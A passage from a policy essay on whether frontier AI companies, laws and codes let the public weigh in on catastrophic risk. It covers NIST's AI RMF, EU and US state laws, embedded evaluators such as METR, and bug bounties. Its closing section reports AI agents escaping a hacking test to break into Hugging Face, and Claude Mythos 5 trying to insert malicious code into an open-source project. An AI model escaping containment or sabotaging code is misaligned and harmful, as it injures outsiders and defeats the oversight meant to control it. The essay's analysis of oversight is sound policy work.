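Frontier frameworks only partly match the AI RMF's provisions for users. OpenAI suggests "internal and external user reports" as evidence that a model behaves as intended, and reports of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's restrictions, as evidence about its safeguards. This resembles Measure 3.3, because complaints can inform the company's assessment of a system. However, the suggestions are in an appendix of illustrations that OpenAI says it may not follow, and they don't give users a right to a reply or an appeal.

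Google DeepMind tries to learn from monitoring and incidents after release, which could reveal problems that users experience. Monitoring differs from consultation because the company decides what to look for. Anthropic's formal channel for reporting breaches of its policy is for staff. Both companies also mention bug bounties, but these suit people with technical skill more than ordinary users.

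These omissions can reasonably be defended, because frontier frameworks are narrow by design and all three companies have other policies for everyday harms. Anthropic refers readers to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. Google DeepMind describes its framework as a complement to Google's wider responsibility practices. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the *Preparedness Framework* in 2025, partly because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, and now handles it elsewhere. A user who wants to complain that a chatbot manipulated her may therefore be able to do so under one of those other policies.

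The defence doesn't work when a catastrophic-risk safeguard causes the harm. In the hospital example from the previous section, a filter against biological weapons removed information that infection-control staff needed. That filter is part of the frontier framework, so rules on complaints about it naturally belong there too. Anthropic provides for exemptions from such filters for trusted users, which would help a hospital that knew to apply, but one that simply received a bad answer would have to rely on some other process.

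People who never use a product have even less to rely on. The AI RMF provides for letting people like the open-source maintainer who caught Mythos 5's malicious code report problems, and for notifying them of incidents. None of the three frontier frameworks provides for either. The gap may be narrowing outside the frameworks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 account of the company's practices, has a section on incident response and disclosure. Telling people what happened to them would match Manage 4.3, but it would still only inform them.

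### The public and the amount of acceptable risk

The NIST framework and the frontier frameworks differ less in how they treat the general public than their overall contrast suggests. NIST doesn't name the public in any subcategory. Anthropic and OpenAI promise to publish risk information, which is more concrete than anything the AI RMF says about the public. OpenAI writes that it shares what it learns so that society can make "well-informed choices". Anthropic has to go further if it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to competitors' models and the risk from the industry as a whole is high. Its Risk Report must then describe what it has done to raise public awareness.

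The main gap is that no frontier framework includes a step for consulting the public or a sample of it. A company that applied the AI RMF's provisions on affected communities to the threat of a pandemic would have to do this, because a pandemic could affect anyone.

OpenAI almost certainly knew of NIST's approach. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit California and EU law, names the AI RMF among the standards that inform its work on frontier risks. Consultation is also standard in risk management beyond AI. ISO 31000, the general international standard, includes communication and consultation with internal and external stakeholders at every step of the process. OpenAI still calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but that document has no equivalent provision for consultation.

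This matters most when a company decides how much risk is acceptable, which test scores cannot determine. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Its safety committee judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, and its chief executive can accept the remaining risk. Google DeepMind asks whether the remaining risk is "acceptable" and aims for proportionate measures that balance safety with innovation. It acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

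Anthropic is the most explicit about the trade-off, which is to its credit. It aims to ensure that the benefits of its models exceed their downsides "from the perspective of the world at large", and each Risk Report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make that judgement without the public's involvement, and the board and the trust must also approve it if a comparison with competitors plays a major role.

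All three frameworks also let the companies take competitors into account. OpenAI, for instance, may lower its safeguards if another company releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards. It must first conclude that this won't meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. These are real constraints, but the public would learn of the new level of risk only through an announcement.

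Astra shows how much this discretion covers. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI said it would halt further development of a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity until it had specified adequate safeguards. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Astra then reached it, and OpenAI said the model needed stronger safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI specifies those safeguards and decides whether they are adequate. An outside expert might advise the company if asked. People whose hospitals and banks might be attacked had no formal way to argue for a longer halt.

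The companies also revise their frameworks without public consultation, whereas NIST took comments on two drafts of the AI RMF. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. OpenAI's safety committee recommends changes to company leadership, and Google DeepMind's corporate governance bodies review its updates. OpenAI thanked internal teams, external researchers and industry peers for their contributions when it announced version 2 in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

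Anthropic's pace of revision partly explains why it did not hold a full comment period for each version of its policy. It issued five versions between February and July 2026, while NIST has kept version 1.0 in place since January 2023. A comment period for each revision would have delayed useful corrections. But some of the revisions only clarified wording, while version 3.0 was a comprehensive rewrite. Anthropic could have consulted on the rewrite and made the smaller changes without delay.

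### SaferAI's scores

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what these frameworks commit companies to. They worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practices in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Each score came with supporting quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement.

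The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, the study's "peer ceiling."

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risks | 20% | 75% |

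The gap is widest in governance, where companies can copy established arrangements without waiting for new science. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues criticised the use of phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, a pattern also found in the clauses on outsiders. They concluded that the frameworks are better at helping companies improve their own risk management than at helping others hold those companies to account.

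Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Most described unacceptable outcomes with words like "severe" and gave no measurable limit. One criterion in this area is whether a company holds public consultations or seeks guidance from regulators when it sets its tolerance. Nearly all the companies scored 0% on this criterion, and Google DeepMind scored 10%.

This is the most direct quantitative evidence of a gap, but the criterion gives credit for either of two very different activities. A private meeting with a regulator could earn credit, as could a national citizens' assembly, so even a high score wouldn't prove that the public had taken part. The near-universal zeros are easier to interpret, because the graders found neither activity in those texts. Google DeepMind's 10% is weak evidence of public participation, since a reference to governments could have earned it.

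The criterion also has little effect on the totals. It accounts for a tenth of the risk-tolerance score, so Google DeepMind's 10% added one percentage point to that score. An exemplary public consultation would have added at most ten points to a company's risk-tolerance score, and fewer to its overall result. The low totals therefore mostly reflect other weaknesses, and the 18% median does not measure how badly companies treat the public.

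The study has other limits, some acknowledged in the paper. It scored what companies had written, not what they did, and looked for the presence of commitments more than their quality. Scoring also involved judgement. The benchmark came from SaferAI's earlier work, and a different view of good risk management could produce a different ranking. SaferAI had also helped G42, an Emirati technology company, write one of the twelve frameworks. Publishing the reasons for each score reduces that problem, because readers can check them, but doesn't remove it.

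Several of the frameworks have changed since then. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, adding Risk Reports and new rules on external review, and Google DeepMind added a section on governance. Some scores might now be higher, but Anthropic's zeros on public consultation would probably remain because its new rules concern review by specialists.

### Why the companies rely on experts

The companies rarely explain in their frameworks why they choose experts over other outsiders. The fullest explanation comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

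One argument for consulting specialists rather than the general public is that companies lack the data to estimate these risks directly. A nuclear plant engineer can use records of past failures to estimate how often a valve will fail. No comparable record exists for pandemics that started with help from AI, and companies must also prepare for models they haven't built yet. They therefore depend on specialists to work out the threat models, and any numbers they use often come from expert estimates. A microbiologist can identify the laboratory step where amateurs usually fail, which a random group of citizens almost certainly can't do.

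Secrecy also puts a practical limit on what a company can show a large group. A detailed account of how a model could help with a weapon might help an attacker, and Anthropic reserves the right to redact such material from its reports. OpenAI cites classification as an obstacle to nuclear work. But people don't need to see instructions for making a virus to discuss risk levels, such as whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic is tolerable.

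The Forum also argues that extreme risks are less contentious than other AI risks. People in different cultures may disagree about what counts as an offensive image, for example, but governments everywhere generally recognise mass-casualty weapons as a danger. The Forum concludes that this makes extreme risks well suited to the methods of safety engineering. The argument is persuasive about which outcomes to prevent, since hardly anyone wants a pandemic. But people who agree on that can still disagree strongly about how much risk of one to accept in return for faster medical research, and about who should bear the burden of caution.

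The Forum appears to recognise this. It lists "determining acceptable risk-benefit tradeoffs" among the areas where its members still have work to do, and says that this "requires inclusive public discourse and diverse stakeholder input to represent collective priorities". That is a stronger statement about the public than any in the frameworks of the three companies, all of which belong to the Forum. The Forum also divides the work sensibly, with experts identifying how a catastrophe could happen and a wider group helping to decide how much risk is worth taking.

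However, "discourse" is a broad term that could include newspaper articles and conference debates, which a company could follow closely without changing a threshold. The Forum doesn't say who would organise the discussion, how participants would be chosen or what a company would do with the result. Elsewhere in the report, the Forum says that developers regularly meet external stakeholders from academia, government and industry to discuss extreme risks.

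## What laws and codes require

No major law or code on frontier AI requires companies to ask the public how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. The EU's code of practice comes closest. It lists community consultation as one way to gather information about risk, but companies may choose other ways. California and New York require companies to publish information and report serious incidents. The United Kingdom has no frontier AI law, although a parliamentary committee has proposed new legal duties.

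Three duties that these texts contain or could contain are easy to confuse. Disclosure means that a company tells the public something, for instance by posting its safety framework online. Reporting by the public means that someone outside the company tells it or a regulator that something has gone wrong. Consultation means that the company asks people what they think before making a decision and considers their answers. A member of the public could read a framework or report an incident, but only consultation would bring her view of the risk to the people deciding whether to take it.

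| Instrument | Disclosure to the public | Reporting by the public | Consultation of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Companies tell users and third parties about direct reporting channels, if they exist | Optional |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Frameworks and transparency reports | State channel for critical safety incidents | No duty |
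| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frameworks and transparency reports | The 72-hour reporting duty falls on developers | No duty |
| NIST AI RMF (voluntary) | Incidents and errors, to affected communities | Channel for problems and appeals | Feedback from outside the team, including on likely impacts |

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a category of large-scale harm that includes catastrophic risk. A company can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how it meets those duties, or comply by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026, for example by demanding information or recalling a model. For models already on the market when the duties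 began in August 2025, enforcement starts in 2027.

Measure 3.1 in the safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company to look beyond its own model for information about each systemic risk, "using methods such as" the eight it lists. Most are desk research or expert work, such as literature reviews, incident databases and expert panels. The last is "lay interviews, surveys, community consultations, or other participatory research methods". The phrase "such as", and an "and/or" before the last item, make this last method optional. A company could comply by reading the literature and interviewing virologists, without speaking to anyone else.

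This lay research is meant to investigate matters such as how models affect people, including vulnerable groups, so it suits a risk like manipulation better than one like biological weapons. As under the AI RMF, a company that ran such a survey would learn about its model's effects but would not have to ask anyone what level of risk they would accept.

A company that chose the optional step of consulting the public would have to take what it learned into account when modeling a risk and deciding whether that risk is acceptable, so it could not properly ignore the results. Consultation could also become expected. Companies must use "appropriate" methods, which can mean best practice, and the Code defines best practice by what the providers of these models accept as best. As long as hardly any company consults the public, the EU's AI Office has little basis for demanding it. If several companies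 began to, the rest would find it harder to explain why they did not.

Other passages about outsiders also require little. In the recitals, which state principles, signatories recognise the importance of engaging "expert or lay representatives of civil society". Under Measure 3.5, a company that monitors a model after release must take into account eleven example methods. These include collecting user feedback and holding "frequent dialogues with affected stakeholders", but the company need not adopt either.

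The same measure is much firmer about experts. The company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version of the model, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already shown to be safe. The company can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay the release of their findings for more than 30 business days. None of the three companies' own frameworks protects independent evaluators this specifically.

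The Code also requires companies to tell users "and other third parties" about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents. The open-source maintainer who caught Mythos 5's malicious code could use such a channel. Companies must themselves report to the AI Office within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within fifteen days if it has seriously harmed someone's health. The report must identify the victim or affected group. The Code does not require the company to tell that group what happened, but a company following Manage 4.3 of the AI RMF would do so.

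Companies give the AI Office their framework and a report on each model, both almost unredacted. They publish summaries of these documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

A company must also describe "whether and, if so, by what process" input from external actors influences its decision to go ahead with a model. As with the "if at all" in the Seoul commitments, a company can answer that outside input plays no part. But it must give that answer to a regulator, which makes it harder to avoid the question.

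The independent experts who drafted the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice consulted more widely than the Code requires companies to. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) puts the number of participants at nearly 1,000. Participants belonged to a plenary and could join working groups and comment on drafts. Access was not equal. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, model providers and member states would have dedicated workshops at that stage, while the chairs planned to invite civil society and downstream businesses to additional ones.

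COMMUNIA's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) contains the feedback form for the code's first draft. The form allowed 2,000 characters per answer and asked which technical topics, such as model architecture and training data, needed more detail. This was a real consultation, but it was for organisations and specialists who already followed the subject, and a bus driver would have struggled to find a question she could answer.

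### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires a large frontier developer to write a safety framework, comply with it and "clearly and conspicuously publish" it online. Before deploying a new frontier model, a developer must also publish a transparency report that includes a way for a person to contact the company. The law has no rules on what the company should do with the messages.

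The developer must explain in its framework how it approaches several matters, including the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. The developer can choose all of these assessors itself. It must also state in its transparency report how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require an equivalent statement about the public.

Another item on the list is how the company incorporates national and international standards. The AI RMF is an obvious candidate, so its engagement provisions could end up in a legal document indirectly. This link is weak, because a company could draw on the framework's advice about testing and leave out Govern 5.

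SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to set up a mechanism through which "a member of the public" can report a critical safety incident. This channel is stronger than anything in the frontier frameworks because it doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. But it covers only critical safety incidents, which mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. A maintainer who stopped malicious code before it hurt anyone might not have such an incident to report. The wrong answer about isolation periods that the nurse noticed in the hospital example probably wouldn't qualify either, unless it led to something far worse.

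People who use the channel may learn little about what happens afterward. CalMatters' *SB 53*, a page on the bill, says the law exempts three kinds of document from California's Public Records Act: incident reports, assessments of catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models, and certain employees' reports. Some of this secrecy is justified, since an incident report could describe a weakness that nobody has fixed. But the exemption covers whole reports, so outsiders can't use the records law to check how the state or a company responded.

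According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), SB 53 protects whistleblowers who tell regulators or their employer about violations of the law or about a danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on the investigation of their reports. The AI RMF and the frontier frameworks don't include this kind of reply to feedback, and SB 53 requires it only for people inside the company.

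The law's main penalty depends on what a developer chooses to put in its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating that framework, though it's unclear what would count as a violation. A promise to seek outside views "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break, whereas it would be easy to check whether a developer had convened a citizens' panel it promised.

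### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, which is also the deadline for large frontier developers to register with the state. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold.

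Under New York's AI safety law, large developers must publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers must publish transparency reports and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) emphasises that these incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. None of these duties involves asking the public for its views.

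In New York, a new research centre at Binghamton University will also assess advanced AI systems and help the state review companies' frameworks, according to the Taiwanese news report *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026). The state, rather than the companies, will choose these reviewers, which answers one objection to external expert review but doesn't bring in anyone who isn't an expert.

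Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which takes effect in 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress had passed no general law on private AI systems by early November 2026, but several proposals could change or displace the state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The draft also includes twice-yearly audits of frontier companies. Labour unions, consumer groups and House Democrats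 opposed the draft, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

The audits would strengthen expert oversight. But the three-year bar would probably stop California and New York from enforcing much of their frontier AI laws, and Californians could lose their state reporting channel unless Congress created another.

A Senate draft bill from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The power to block releases would matter more for accountability than anything now in force in the United States, because companies would no longer always make the final decision on a release. However, federal officials could make that decision without consulting anyone.

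### The UK committee's answer

British MPs have been more direct than American legislators about who should decide which risks society should accept. In *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that these decisions "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". The first of the ten gaps it identified in the UK's arrangements was the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds.

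The UK relies on companies' voluntary cooperation with the AI Security Institute. The committee noted that this doesn't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents or action when public and company assessments of safety differ. The UK also lacks mandatory incident reporting, adequate protection for whistleblowers and a power for somebody outside the company to halt deployment.

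The committee wants research, innovation and academic institutions to inform the government's decisions. The public takes part through Parliament. In a debate on 4 June, a member of the House of Lords had asked for more, calling for "public engagement across this" and quoting the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, on how far the government's approach had drifted from public attitudes (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

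On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the committee's chair that people should see that day as "the start of a new conversation about AI". Byrne (2026) wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* that Burnham had taken up many of the report's principles. Neither the committee's recommendations nor Burnham's remarks have yet created a legal duty.

### Whether a legislature is enough

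The committee's position rests on the familiar argument that the public already has a say through elected legislators, who hear evidence, weigh benefits against dangers and answer for the result at the next election. If a legislature has decided how companies must manage catastrophic risk, a separate consultation by each company would duplicate that process. It might also give extra influence to people who have time to attend.

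This is a good argument where a legislature has decided how much risk is acceptable, but the state laws decide only part of that. New York, for example, defines a catastrophic risk partly by "the death of, or serious injury to, more than fifty people". That sets how severe an outcome must be, but a risk tolerance also needs a probability, and the companies choose that, not the elected legislators. If one company accepted a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of contributing to such an event and another accepted one in a million, both could publish their frameworks and follow them, even though the first would be accepting a thousand times as much risk on other people's behalf.

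Companies mostly haven't chosen numerical risk tolerances either. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company without an explicit tolerance sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, which makes the tolerance hard for anyone else to examine. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not clearly state the level of catastrophic risk from AI systems, 張 reported. They also would not commit to automatically holding back a model that hadn't passed independent safety tests. Legislators can hardly approve a level of risk on the public's behalf without knowing what it is.

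The EU has a partial remedy in Measure 4.1 of the Code, which requires companies to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, add a safety margin and justify to the AI Office why the result is acceptable. The Commission can challenge a poor justification. But the company still writes the criteria, and the Code sets no limit on the probability of a disaster. Voters can influence the criteria only indirectly, through EU institutions and then the AI Office, and most will see the document containing them only in summary, if at all.

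The argument is weaker still for people outside the country where a company is based. The British committee noted that most of the advanced models come from firms based in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. A Californian can vote for the legislators who regulate OpenAI and Anthropic, but a British patient who would suffer in the same pandemic can't. Parliament can act for her only where it has jurisdiction over the company, or through an international agreement.

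## What companies do in practice and what the incidents of 2026 showed

No major law requires frontier companies to consult the public, so the companies decide whether to do it. The evidence about what they do is thin. It consists of one set of interviews that began in 2022, a few pilots, the terms on which companies now give outside evaluators access, and what became known after AI agents attacked outsiders in the summer of 2026. Most of it suggests that companies have become much more open to specialists but hardly more open to anyone else.

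### Interviews inside AI companies

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going public* (2023) is still the closest look at everyday practice. It draws on interviews with nine practitioners who worked on public participation in commercial AI labs and three outside experts who knew the industry. The interviews began in spring 2022, well before ChatGPT came out, and ended the following winter. They are now dated, but nobody seems to have published a comparable set from the frontier companies since.

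The interviewees named 19 participatory methods, from citizens' juries and cooperatives to surveys and requests for comment, but that count includes methods they had only heard about, some of them from outside the technology sector. Of the methods in actual use, consultation came up most often. In some cases the companies consulted specialists in law, education or health rather than the public. One practitioner said that such experts usually sign a non-disclosure agreement, and that whatever they work on becomes the company's intellectual property. Experts working on those terms may well improve a product, but they will struggle to tell anyone what they advised or whether the company listened.

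Teams also tended to consult outsiders late, when they wanted quick reactions to something they had already built, whereas Map 1.6 of the AI RMF places this consultation before the design.

The interviewees' explanations were mostly organizational. Participation takes money and time, and product teams exist to ship products. The people who cared about participation often worked in separate teams with no control over the product, and it wasn't always clear whose job engagement was. Companies also had little reason to publish what they had tried, because an honest account of a clumsy project invites criticism. As a result, practitioners could rarely learn from other companies' attempts. The Ada Lovelace Institute adds that Meta dissolved its responsible innovation team in September 2022 and Microsoft laid off its entire ethics and society team in March 2023. Such teams would presumably have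 run this work.

Some of the reluctance came from people who believed in participation. One practitioner described how bad it looks when a company ships something that hurts a community and then rushes to that community for help fixing it. Some interviewees wondered whether no engagement would be better than harmful engagement.

They also had doubts about applying these methods to general-purpose models. One of them pointed out that a medical device has a specific intended use that people can discuss, and a general-purpose model doesn't. This is a serious difficulty for everyday harms, where the company has to work out whom to talk to. The objection is weaker for catastrophic risk, because frontier frameworks start from particular threat models. A group of citizens could discuss whether a company should sell a model that might help a science graduate make a biological weapon, and how sure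 the company should be of its safeguards first. The institute notes that deliberation works best when people have a clearly defined problem and plenty of background information.

Twelve interviews can't show how common any practice is. Several interviewees were unwilling to give details of their projects, and the institute accepts that companies may do more than it found. The institute also considered the paid workers whose ratings train chatbots, a large group of outsiders who do shape AI models. It decided that their work doesn't count as participation, because the company normally sets the rating criteria and nobody asks the workers how the technology should be designed or governed.

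More recent evidence is similar but less direct. *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), a practical guide by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and SocietyInside for organisations that build AI, draws on ECNL's interviews with experts on stakeholder engagement. It still describes the common form of engagement as consultation, in which participants give input but have no control over the result.

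### A pilot at Discord

In 2023 and 2024, ECNL also piloted its method at Discord, a social media platform, working in particular with the team that builds machine-learning models for safety. Those models flag content, help educate users, and moderate abuse and harassment. The pilot focused on teenagers and aimed to find out whether the method could improve how Discord dealt with outside stakeholders.

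The method has three parts: a purpose that participants share, a process they can trust, and a visible effect on decisions. The third part requires an organisation to be open with participants about the trade-offs when it decides against what they wanted. Neither the AI RMF's subcategories nor the frontier frameworks include this kind of explanation.

ECNL and SocietyInside credit much of the pilot's success to the backing of Discord's chief legal officer and senior director of policy, and to ECNL's direct contact with machine-learning, product and engineering staff instead of only with the policy or communications departments. Conversations with these staff were franker about technical limits and gave ECNL "direct opportunities to influence product design and development". In the Ada Lovelace interviews, by contrast, practitioners complained of indifferent managers and isolated teams.

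An opportunity to influence a design is weaker evidence than an actual change to it, and ECNL was judging its own method. Discord is also an easier setting than a frontier developer because its safety team knows who its users are and what harassment looks like. Consulting an expert civil-society group is also different from consulting the general public. But ECNL found many engineers keen to take part, which is evidence against the idea that they have no use for outsiders.

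Over the same two years ECNL supported the city of Amsterdam, which was developing "scan bikes", an image-recognition service for public spaces. People in those spaces have not chosen to use the system, so they resemble the bystanders in a catastrophic-risk decision more than Discord's users do. Amsterdam drew up a full engagement plan, with goals, methods and a budget, and brought citizens' input into the design. Unlike a frontier company, however, a city government answers to voters.

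### Evaluators inside the companies

Frontier companies have put far more effort into expert scrutiny. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. The evaluators would report incidents, check that the company keeps its safety commitments, and help assess how it trains its models.

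A team of six from METR moved into Anthropic's offices the following month. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have desks and company equipment. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Earlier in the year, METR had reviewed several companies from outside for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

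| Arrangement | Who does the assessing | What they may publish | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of several companies, February to March 2026 | METR | A public report, after a private one for each company | Non-public information that it does not approve for release |
| Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six METR staff, with other evaluators on narrower terms | METR's own risk assessments | Sensitive material, though it has no veto over a report |
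| OpenAI, from November 2026 | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope | Their own findings | Confidential information; OpenAI can also ask for a delay |

In each case the company decides whom to let in. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that Anthropic cannot block METR's conclusions. That is a real protection, but it does not cover all the evidence behind those conclusions. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

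METR had negotiated the right to say when Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It printed a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they have to take METR's word for what is in them. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid speeding up other developers. That reason is respectable, since faster competitors could add to the danger, but it is also convenient for a company with rivals, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted text it covers.

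Critics disagree about what is wrong with these arrangements. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but those supervisors are backed by the state, while METR is there by invitation.

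METR said in an earlier note, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". In August 2026 it announced funding commitments of around $71 million, raised over six months. The money should help with staffing but gives METR no new power over anyone.

Gyges is probably too dismissive of the arrangement. In November, METR also said publicly that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Public criticism like this gives a company a reason to be careful with its next report, even if the evaluator can't stop a release.

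Another complaint is that a few small organisations do most of the assessment work. METR, for example, is assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that critics ask why the companies don't use established cybersecurity and incident-response firms. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

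Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that scientists have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for anyone to verify. Without rules like those auditors use to check a company's accounts, evaluators have to rely heavily on judgement. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't test that judgement or build standards from it.

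Even if companies fixed all of this, embedded evaluation would still be external expert review, not public participation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company therefore shows the information to experts, who pass on their evidence and conclusions.

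The evaluators estimate how dangerous a model is, but the company's executives still decide whether to accept the danger. On the four-level scale, the company consults the evaluators, or at most involves them, and it informs the public through what the evaluators publish. The retired bus driver is better informed than she was a year ago, but she has no more say in the executives' decision.

### Bug bounties

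Bug bounties, one of the feedback channels that the NIST Playbook suggests, are the closest frontier companies come to open participation, because the least restricted programs accept people the company has not chosen.

Automated systems may now take over much of the work of searching for flaws. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that an automated internal system had met the company's goal of matching the participants in its bug bounty. This is mostly good for safety, because such a system can search around the clock and start on a new model long before the company would want outsiders to see it.

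Anthropic's automated search lacks the independence of human researchers. The company decides what the system looks for and sees its findings first, and if it shelves one, outsiders may never learn of it. A human researcher who finds the same thing can press the company for an answer and, if the bounty's terms allow it, go public. People also think of possible problems that the designers of an automated search did not.

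Bounties already attracted no reports of safeguards that block too much, because they typically pay people for getting past a safeguard. The nurse in the hospital example would have had nothing to claim for, and neither the bounty nor its automated counterpart would have collected her complaint.

In guidance from October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advise developers to test the controls on their agents with both people and AI systems. The guidance also warns against relying on AI alone to monitor and restrain agents during tests, a risk that the incidents of that summer had already shown. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress the same month that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems for these tasks, because there is too much data for people to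 read.

### The attacks of July 2026

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents escaped an OpenAI test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. In the same month, Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project during a test at the UK's AI Security Institute, as the first section described.

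Johnson reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from test environments over the summer and hacked real organisations and websites. Many of the companies' researchers thought that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened. If they are right, many of the people affected have never found out, and would have seen either nothing or an intrusion by an unknown hacker.

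The publicly known victims were in very different positions. Hugging Face is a prominent technology company with its own security staff, and people at OpenAI would respond if it contacted them. It has since gained more standing, as Anthropic says the two companies are in early discussions about Hugging Face joining Anthropic's outside evaluators. People who keep their models on the platform also had a stake in its security, but they would have to rely on Hugging Face to speak for them.

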